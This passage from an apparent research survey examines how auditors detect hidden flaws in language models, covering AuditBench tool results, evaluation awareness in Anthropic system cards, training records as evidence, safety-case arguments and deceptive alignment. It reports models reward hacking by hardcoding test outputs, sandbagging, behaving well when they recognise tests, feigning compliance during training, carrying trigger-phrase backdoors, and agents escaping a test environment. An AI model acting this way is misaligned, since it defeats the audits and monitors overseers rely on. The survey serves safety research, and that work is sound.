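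Text completion probably suits document-trained models because a model that has learned from documents about PRISM-4 can write more of them. User sampling worked similarly on a transcript-trained model that favoured Anthropic researchers. When the model had to write the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. In both cases, the tool got the model to reproduce something like its training data, which an auditor with access to that data could have read directly.

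Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test how well an auditor would do knowing only the training method. Their results suggest that this knowledge would help in choosing tools, but perhaps not by much. Scaffolded text completion had the best overall average, so an auditor who had seen these results would already choose it without knowing the training method, and learning that a model was trained on documents wouldn't change that choice. An auditor who learned that a model belonged to the hardest group would avoid harmful tools, but the tool chosen instead would be hardly better than chat.

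The training method may matter more for interpreting an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw, and the auditor follows up all ten guesses and confirms none. If the audit would have found a real flaw 87% of the time, the remaining chance of a flaw is

0.2 × 0.13 / (0.2 × 0.13 + 0.8) ≈ 3%.

If the audit would have found the flaw only 31% of the time, the remaining chance that the model has it is about 15%. An auditor who doesn't know how the model was trained can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Even an auditor who does know has to assume that success rates on implanted flaws also apply to flaws that arise in ordinary training.

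AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Including clean models can make the task much harder. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise with two models that deliberately underperformed on some tests and three that didn't. The auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

Some of the models may also not reliably show their planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If a model rarely shows its behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it is little evidence that the auditor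 did poorly. The use of Qwen as the control suggests that these were the benchmark's smaller Qwen versions, so the Llama results may not be affected.

### Why agents didn't use good evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative output when tested separately but didn't improve the agent's audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version found reliably. Both versions used the same underlying technique, but the scaffolding added the persistence and variety that the agent lacked.

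Noisy tools also led agents to use effective methods less. In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which led the agent to investigate problems that didn't exist.

Agents had the most trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the answer, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents used evidence more easily when it suggested a subject they could ask about directly. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, autoencoder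 features about regulation raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, and activation oracles raised it to 14.

Training records could easily have the same problems. They are much longer than any of these tools' outputs, and a large post-training dataset will contain many odd examples unrelated to any flaw. An agent that misreads 50 summaries from Petri may do no better with two million training examples. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

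### No tool compared a model with its predecessor

In all 13 configurations, the agent examines only the finished model and never sees the original Llama model, although the original is public and would have been a natural comparison. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the original, but the tool reports only which features are active in the flawed model, not which have become more active. The agent would therefore have to pick out a feature that fine-tuning had strengthened from all the ordinary features active on the same prompts.

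AuditBench therefore can't show how model diffing compares with the best tools it tested. In two other studies, agents were much better at identifying the subject of fine-tuning when they had results from the Activation Difference Lens or Diff Mining, but those studies used different models and a different measure of success from AuditBench. The agents without these results could also query the earlier model, so the gain came from the comparison method, and the studies didn't measure how much access to the earlier model helps.

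### Access, data and compute

Outside auditors often have to negotiate for what they need. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far three resources can replace one another: access to a model's internals, data (the number of queries or transcripts), and compute. In each experiment, the auditor trains a probe, here a small network, to give the verdict, and compute is the size of that probe.

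The first of three tasks was to estimate how far a small classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people. Seeing the classifier's internals hardly helped, because the answer depends only on its outputs. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access to internals mattered far more for catching a developer who reports a classifier's answer to an input other than the one the auditor sent. With only the final prediction, the probe did no better than chance, however much data and compute it had. Adding the logit raised its ROC-AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05.

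For detecting lies, they used transcripts from four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights:

| What the probe used | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and output probabilities | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The figures are average ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Using activations from one layer with 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than using no activations with 3,000 transcripts, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An outside auditor who wants to detect lies might therefore ask for one layer's activations, which a company may be more willing to grant than full access.

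Probes work best when the auditor knows what kind of lie to look for. Those with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training, but 0.67 on other kinds. More data usually made this worse for probes with hidden layers, probably because they learned details specific to their training examples. The number of transcripts an auditor has is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will handle a kind of lie nobody anticipated.

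Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, weights, documentation or logs, though they suggest all four as extensions. They cite a 2025 auditing exercise in which a team with the weights and the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This is the most direct evidence that such access helps, but only four teams took part, and because the weights and the data were provided together, it is unclear which one mattered.

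In practice, outsiders may get far less. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers did the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

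### Comparisons in Anthropic's system cards

Developers can compare versions of their own models, and Anthropic has published some of its results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes two comparisons. In one, researchers used a single sparse autoencoder to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. On tests designed to elicit misbehavior, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had increased most.

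The other comparison used Goodfire's method to amplify the differences between the model's logits and those of an earlier snapshot, and between its logits and those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model produced more statements that it was in a test, often sooner. Its responses also became noticeably blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery.

These results raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. Anthropic checked this by suppressing 14 directions related to fiction or testing while the model responded to 100 tempting scenarios. Without suppression, the model mentioned being tested over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less, and suppressing some of them led to misbehaviour in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random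 features equally strongly led to no misbehaviour.

An auditor should therefore conclude that a perfect score on those scenarios overstates how well the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Comparing snapshots contributed only partly to this finding. Researchers had already noticed that the model mentioned tests more often as training went on, and only four of the 14 directions came from comparing snapshots. They found the others by looking for relevant features or by contrasting pairs of prompts. The features also only weakly predicted when an earlier snapshot would misbehave without intervention, so much of its behaviour had other causes.

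For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic inspected the ten features whose activation rose most between several post-training checkpoints. In the blackmail tests, a feature for storytelling prose ranked second. Anthropic says the meaning of this change is unclear, though the model might have come to treat the scenarios as fiction. Another feature, which promoted the words "loyal" and "faithful", rose early in post-training and was active on tool calls and seemingly random parts of images. Comparing checkpoints produced these leads with little effort, but each would need its own experiment before an auditor could base a conclusion on it.

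More recent cards also use methods that examine one version of a model at a time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic lists activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes using a Claude model as an investigator that reads transcripts together with plain-language descriptions of the activations. In one case, the model under investigation claimed that a game strategy had won in its test runs, but the descriptions indicated that it knew it had run no tests.

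All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot, and the analysis does not compare them with the final model's activations, so readers have to assume that the findings apply to the released model. Anthropic does use its training record elsewhere in the assessment. The card includes a review of training data, which covers reward hacking and lying in reinforcement learning.

Outside testers face a similar problem when the version they test differs from the one released. The UK AI Security Institute spent eight days testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and found no sabotage of research. The released version differed somewhat; for instance, it mentioned tests more often. Anthropic judged from its own comparison that the institute would have found no sabotage in that version either, so applying the institute's finding to the released model depends on Anthropic's judgement.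 Outside testers of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and a tester with both can at least compare their behaviour.

### An experiment to isolate the value of training records

No study described here compares how well the same auditor does on the same model with and without the model's training record. The closest is *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), which gave Petri's auditing agent transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark. With the transcripts, the agent drew out more reward hacking in all four pairings of auditor and target. In one pairing, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10.

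The auditing agent benefited mainly from a description of what to test, rather than from transcripts of the model's past behaviour. The transcripts came with the benchmark's abstract, and when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, they got most of the same increase. The effect also disappeared when they framed the task differently, and the transcripts had no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

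An experiment on training records would need similar controls. The same agent, with the same budget, could audit each model under several conditions:

| What the agent gets besides the finished model | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting point |
| The earlier checkpoint, to question but not inspect | The value of having a predecessor |
| The earlier checkpoint and a tool such as Diff Mining | The value of a systematic comparison |
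| A short description of the training method | The value of knowing the method |
| The training data | The value of the data |
| Another model's training data | The effect of extra reading material alone |

Running every condition with and without access to activations would show whether records and internals work better together than their separate gains suggest.

Half of the models should have only harmless fine-tuning, and the agent should be allowed to report that it found no flaw, so that researchers can count false alarms. The flaws in the other models should not be obvious from the training data. In AuditBench, half of each transcript dataset comes from scenarios built around the hidden behaviour, so reading a few dozen examples would probably reveal it. A better test would hide the relevant examples in a large, ordinary post-training dataset, or use emergent misalignment.

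Testing more behaviours would be more informative than running more audits, since 16 audits of one model reveal little about the next model. But researchers could start with the models, training data and agent that Sheshadri and colleagues have released. The original Llama model is also public, so a first version would mainly require adding the clean models.

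## Whether partial understanding and training records together can support a safety claim

An auditor who finds a hidden flaw can report it without understanding the rest of the network. A developer about to release a model usually wants to claim that a certain flaw is absent, which is much harder. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model into a coding assistant and wants to claim that no phrase in a prompt will make it insert security holes. The company can't explain the whole network, and the training data don't show what the network learned. To combine the two, it could argue as follows:

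1. The version before fine-tuning was acceptable, in that no phrase made it insert security holes.
2. The record of all training since then is complete and trustworthy.
3. A comparison of the two versions reveals every change that bears on the claim.
4. The company can explain those changes, and show that they are harmless, without explaining the whole network.
5. Therefore, the coding assistant is acceptable too.

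Comparing the two versions is appealing because the company has to examine only what changed. No existing method reveals every relevant change, so the company needs the training record for clues about what to look for, as well as to confirm which version it started from. If a method did reveal every relevant change, the company would need the record only for that confirmation.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe two simple rules for combining confidence in several premises. The first multiplies the confidences, which works if the doubts about the premises are independent. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit on confidence even if the doubts are related. With 95% confidence in each of the four premises, the company could be 81% confident in all of them by the first rule and at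 least 80% by the second. To reach 99% by the second rule, it would need 99.75% confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these rules for general use, partly because separate claims can support each other, but this argument needs all four premises. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which analyses part of a safety case about cyber misuse, very high confidence would probably be hard to reach even for individual claims, and harder for a whole argument.

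### Claims of presence and claims of absence

One good trace can establish that a flaw is present. If an investigator finds a phrase that reliably makes the assistant write insecure code, the network has the flaw, whatever else it contains. To show that no such phrase exists, the investigator has to check every place where the flaw could be.

Software engineers have long faced the same problem. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, recall Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They reply that a long series of tests without failures can still justify some confidence. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass 4,603 independent tests only about 1% of the time, since

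0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01.

After that many successes, one can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the tests represent real use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, and one assumes that the failure rate is higher in that case, the remaining doubt roughly doubles to 2%. If there is a 10% chance, the doubt is about 11%, and more tests of the same kind can never bring it below 10%. The assumption that the tests represent real use is especially doubtful if the model can recognise when it is being tested or has a hidden trigger, because the trigger phrase may be missing from the company's tests but appear in a customer's prompt.

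Inspection has a similar limit. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) how much of a model one would have to understand to rule out a deception circuit, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. One reader proposed running only the part that people understand. If the understood 99.9% were still useful on its own, nobody would have to rule out a deception circuit in the remaining 0.1%.

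This is a good reply in principle, but others in the discussion pointed out two problems. First, existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of a model they address. Second, a sparse reconstruction that people think they understand can carry hidden information, for example in the exact sizes of its activations, so leaving out the unexplained part removes a hidden mechanism only if the explained part doesn't also contain it.

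The company can sometimes prove that fine-tuning left certain answers unchanged without explaining how the network works. Suppose it freezes the original weights, trains only an adapter, and uses ordinary software to switch the adapter on only for coding requests. With the adapter off, the network is exactly the earlier version, so fine-tuning cannot have changed its answers to other requests. The company still has to examine what the adapter does to code, and any safety claim still depends on the earlier version having been acceptable.

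### Flaws that were already there

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows only what fine-tuning changed. If pretraining on public code had already taught the model to write insecure code after a certain phrase, and fine-tuning left that behaviour unchanged, the comparison would not reveal it. The company could have a perfect record of fine-tuning and a perfect explanation of every change, and still wrongly conclude that the model is safe, because it assumed the model was safe before fine-tuning.

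The company could make the weaker claim that fine-tuning added no trigger, which doesn't require the first premise. This claim would have some value if the earlier version had been in wide use for a year without trouble. But fine-tuning can also strengthen an existing feature, as it does in emergent misalignment. To rule this out, the company would need to know which structures in the earlier version could become dangerous after a small change.

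The company could also start the comparison from an earlier point. A network with random weights almost certainly has no phrase that triggers security holes, since it can't write code at all. Starting there makes the first premise easy to defend, but the change the company has to explain is then the entire network. A later starting point would leave less to explain, but the premise would be harder to defend.

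For some claims, developers can make an early starting point more useful by controlling the pretraining data. In the Deep Ignorance project, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers filtered out text related to biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and the capability was difficult to bring out with later fine-tuning. The training record is good evidence about detailed factual knowledge because a model has to get that knowledge from somewhere. The record is weaker evidence about tendencies, which a model can pick up from data that look harmless, as in subliminal learning.

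If the company reuses the argument for each new version, its conclusion about one version becomes the first premise for the next. If each update has a 98% chance of keeping the model acceptable, the chance that ten updates in a row all do so is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The company therefore needs to run new tests on the version it starts from every so often.

### Gaps in the record

Training records are sometimes wrong or incomplete. Anthropic exposed some of its models' written reasoning to the reward function without noticing, and the mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's training data came from a reward used on an earlier model. An outside auditor also has to trust that the developer has handed over complete records.

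An auditor with enough computing power could check part of the training record by replaying it. The auditor would start from a saved checkpoint, train on the listed data with the listed settings, and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. If 100 of 1,000 intervals between checkpoints had false records, replaying 50 chosen at random would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only one interval had a false record, the chance of including it would be 5%. Replaying a sample would therefore probably expose careless record-keeping but could easily miss a single deliberate omission. Small numerical differences between computers might also hide the effect of a few missing examples.

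### Changes that are hard to see or explain

The third premise requires finding every change and identifying which ones matter, and no single method does both. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones reveals every change but not which ones matter. Methods based on features or output scores are better at showing what a change means, but they miss some changes.

Partial understanding and training records together are most likely to miss a change that is spread thinly across the network. Suppose fine-tuning makes 100 components each add 0.05 to the logit for an insecure function call, and the investigator's method reports only contributions above 0.1. The method reports none of them, although together they add 5 to the logit and multiply the odds of the call by about 148. The third premise then fails, even if the earlier version was safe and the record is perfect.

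The company can answer that it doesn't need to detect each contribution, because it could restore large groups of weights to their old values or compare the final logits, where all 100 contributions add up. Either method would reveal the change on a prompt where it occurs, but if the contributions add up only after a rare phrase, the company must first find that phrase. Comparing checkpoints that are closer together narrows down the responsible data but makes each difference even smaller.

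The fourth premise can fail even when the change is easy to see, because a change to a single direction can act through a large mechanism that fine-tuning never touched. An investigator can test whether the direction causes insecure code by removing it and running the model, which requires little knowledge of that mechanism. Showing that the direction is harmless on every prompt requires knowing every effect it could have through the later layers. The premise is therefore much more plausible when the company is explaining a flaw it has found than when it is claiming the model has none.

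The argument can still support a limited conclusion. The company might say that, on specified kinds of prompt, it found no evidence that insecure code had increased by more than a specified amount since the earlier version, and that it had followed up every suspicious item in the data. Each part of that claim can be checked, but it is much weaker than the claim that no trigger exists.

### A model with aims of its own

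The argument is weakest when a model's own aims affect what training does to it. *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (2026) raises the possibility that a system could comply selectively during training to protect its earlier preferences from change.

Suppose the coding assistant's starting version had such an aim, and wrote secure code throughout reinforcement learning only to avoid being altered. Training might then have strengthened only the habit of writing secure code when someone is checking. The logs would accurately list every prompt, answer and reward, but they would mislead a developer who made the usual inference that rewarding secure code made the model more inclined to write it. Comparing versions might not help either, because the aim was there from the start and would cancel out. The first two premises would fail together, while all the evidence looked reassuring.

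Evan Hubinger's *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022) asks leading AI companies to look for models that only pretend to be aligned, and gives some reason to hope that they could be detected. The first such models might be bad at deception. They might misbehave for a small immediate reward, mistake a test for the real world, or hide their plans so poorly that simple tools can detect them. Even if nobody catches deception itself, developers might see earlier signs that involve similar reasoning, such as a model trying to avoid shutdown or giving a worse answer now so that it can help more later.

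If this is right, watching training could rescue the first premise. A developer could identify a checkpoint from before the model was capable of skilled deception and examine everything that happened afterwards. But the developer would have to look at the right time. Suppose clumsy deception lasts for 500 training steps before it becomes skilled, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. There is a 50% chance that a checkpoint falls within that period. If the tools detect clumsy deception 60% of the time, the overall chance of catching it is 30%. Saving checkpoints more often would make it more likely that one falls within the period, but it would not make the tools more reliable.

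Hubinger is more confident that deception would be serious than that it will be visible early. He also notes that a model can be deceptive without thinking about deception. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have a plan for that either. It may have learned only that obeying an overseer is a good general strategy. An interpreter who searched its activations for a plan to seize power would find none, because the model would not have formed one yet.

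Finding deception would not fix it, since further training might only teach the model to hide it better. Hubinger therefore thinks the main benefit of finding it would be to show developers which training methods tend to produce deception, so that they could switch to a substantially different one.

### Whether two checks fail together

So far, the records and the inspection have been parts of one argument. A company could also use them as two separate checks for the same flaw, so that one might catch what the other misses. Suppose that inspecting the network misses 20% of flaws and reviewing the training record misses 30%. For 1,000 flawed models, the results could look like this:

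| | Both checks find the flaw | Only inspection finds it | Only the record review finds it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checks fail independently | 560 | 240 | 140 | 60 |
| Every flaw that inspection misses also escapes the record review | 700 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

If the failures are independent, the two checks together miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of flaws. If they overlap completely, the checks miss 20%, exactly as many as inspection alone, and the record review adds nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

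0.06 + ρ√(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the figure from 6% to 11.5%. It could also fall below 6%, or even to zero, if each check happened to be good at exactly what the other missed.

Whether the two checks fail independently matters most when both find nothing. If a model had a 20% chance of being flawed beforehand, and neither check raises false alarms, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 1.5% if the checks fail independently and 4.8% if their failures overlap completely.

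The more safeguards there are, the more their combined failure rate depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together.

Bloomfield and Littlewood discuss a close parallel from nuclear engineering. The safety case for the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B reactor had two "legs". One concerned the quality of the process that produced the software, much as a training record concerns the process that produced a network, and the other concerned direct examination of the finished software. They think such legs are unlikely to be independent. For example, faults in the finished software would also cast doubt on claims about how carefully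 people had built it.

Inspection and training records probably fail in different cases, so each can catch some problems that the other misses. Reading the training data won't reveal a preference passed on by subliminal learning, but the Activation Difference Lens can. Inspecting the network on ordinary prompts may miss a backdoor, but a search of the fine-tuning data may find the trigger phrase in thousands of examples.

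But some flaws are hard to detect with either training records or a partial understanding of the network. A tendency learned from many slightly biased examples may be hard to notice in a large dataset and may leave only a faint trace in the network. Both checks miss a flaw from pretraining if they cover only later training. A model that feigns compliance could produce reassuring logs and, if it has no active plan, reassuring activations. Dung and Mai judge that strong deceptive tendencies early in development could defeat most of the seven alignment techniques they compare. One of these techniques works on a model's internal representations, and it could fail because developers apply it only after the model has acquired its abilities. Their analysis, which they describe as exploratory, rests on reasoning about the techniques rather than on measured failure rates.

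Using the training record to guide the inspection can further tie the two kinds of evidence together. Investigators who inspect only the features that the training data suggest will miss any others, but narrowing the search this way is also how the record saves work. A separate team that inspected the network without seeing the record would provide more independent evidence, but would have to search a much larger space. A company could have one team follow leads from the record and a smaller team work without it.

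Researchers could measure how much the two checks' failures overlap by running both on models with planted flaws. They would need many models, because inspection would miss the flaws in only about 20 out of 100, and only those 20 could be used to estimate how often the record review fails when inspection does. If the review missed 12 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find in the data than natural ones, which would make the record review look better than it is.

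A second check that finds nothing wrong doesn't always increase confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, found that adding a different kind of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third in an idealised example of a safety system. They also found cases in which a second line of evidence lowered overall confidence even though it was entirely supportive. Something similar could happen with a network if the record shows heavy fine-tuning on a single subject but a comparison of the network before and after finds no change at all. The most likely explanation would be that the comparison isn't working.

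### Complete or partial understanding

If people could understand a network completely, they would not need its training records to argue that it is safe, since they could rule out a flaw by examining the finished weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied part of this idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He wrote that developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error, but might be able to block all of them systematically if they could look inside the model.

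Leo Gao defends trying to understand neural networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program's internal state as it runs, instead of adding print statements one at a time. Each print statement gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

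Gao points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the drink. Their explanation used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a stricter test, which replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over the whole pretraining distribution. To do this, however, they trained new models whose weights are mostly zero, so the result doesn't yet show that existing models can be simplified in the same way. Gao says that every current technique still scores zero on the strictest available measures, and that full understanding may not be possible.

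One reader objected that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires an argument that no hidden structure in the model invalidates the answer. A person could look up the details as needed, but would still have to account for all of them. The reader thought that less rigorous arguments could help, but that these are also difficult to make for networks, where, for example, other components can compensate for one that an experimenter disables.

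Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) sets out the opposing approach. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now worked on problems where it could measure success. The paper's main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's awareness of being tested exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model, and their best method was a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research on them.

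This example shows that partial understanding can reveal a problem, but not that it can rule one out, since suppressing a few directions may leave other ways of recognising a test, and other flaws, untouched. Gao's side is right that claiming a model has no flaws in general requires far more understanding than this. But they don't yet have a method that provides it, so a developer deciding on a release today can't rely on their programme.

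The two sides also disagree about how to measure progress. Gao thinks researchers should develop stricter tests of explanations and try to do better on them, even if the results have no immediate use. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its benefits on practical tasks, partly because it learned little about what sparse autoencoders were good for by measuring how accurately they reproduced activations. The team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. However, Google DeepMind acknowledges that tasks on current models may favour shortcuts that fail on later ones.

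Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He now thinks that neither inspecting a superintelligent model nor testing its behaviour will provide this without a major breakthrough, though he doesn't rule out AI researchers producing one. He still values interpretability as a source of evidence less correlated with other tests. How useful that evidence is depends on how often interpretability and the other tests fail in the same cases.

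### Intervening during training

A developer who watches a run as it happens can do more than decide whether to release the result. Biderman and colleagues count this as a main benefit of studying training. They cite earlier work in which partly trained checkpoints predicted what a finished model would memorise better than smaller, fully trained models did. Barez and colleagues propose a loop with four steps:

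1. Monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, such as a test score or the strength of a feature.
2. Set an acceptable range in advance, and decide what to do if the quantity leaves it.
3. If that happens, intervene by changing the data, the architecture or the training settings, or by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing differently.
4. Test the model again, to make sure that the unwanted property has gone and doesn't return with further training.

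For the coding assistant, the company might monitor how often the model writes insecure code and how strongly a feature for software vulnerabilities is active. If either rose above its limit, the company would go back to the last acceptable checkpoint, remove the suspected data and resume training. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder for the company to explain away a bad result after spending heavily on a run.

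Barez and colleagues report that nobody has published a system that runs the whole loop at scale. The closest example uses persona vectors, which can flag training data in advance. During fine-tuning, movement along the vector for a trait such as sycophancy also tracks changes in the model's personality, and steering along that vector limits how much of the trait the model acquires. These methods cover the main steps of the loop, but only for traits that someone has already named and at one stage of training.

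An intervention can also cause new problems. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the information that remained. Adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's information by about 7.5 times. So the final tests have to cover more than the property that prompted the intervention.

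Repeating the loop also changes what a good result means. Suppose 20% of runs produce a flaw, the monitor misses 20% of flawed runs, and the company restarts training until a run passes. About 4.8% of the runs that pass will be flawed, compared with 20% of all runs. But the monitor has already missed the flaws in those runs, so running it again would provide little new evidence. If the company trained directly against the monitor's score, the model might also learn to avoid detection.

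The company should therefore reserve at least one check for the final model. If that check misses 30% of flaws independently of the monitor, a pass lowers the chance of a remaining flaw from 4.8% to about 1.5%. If it misses every flaw the monitor missed, the chance stays at 4.8%.
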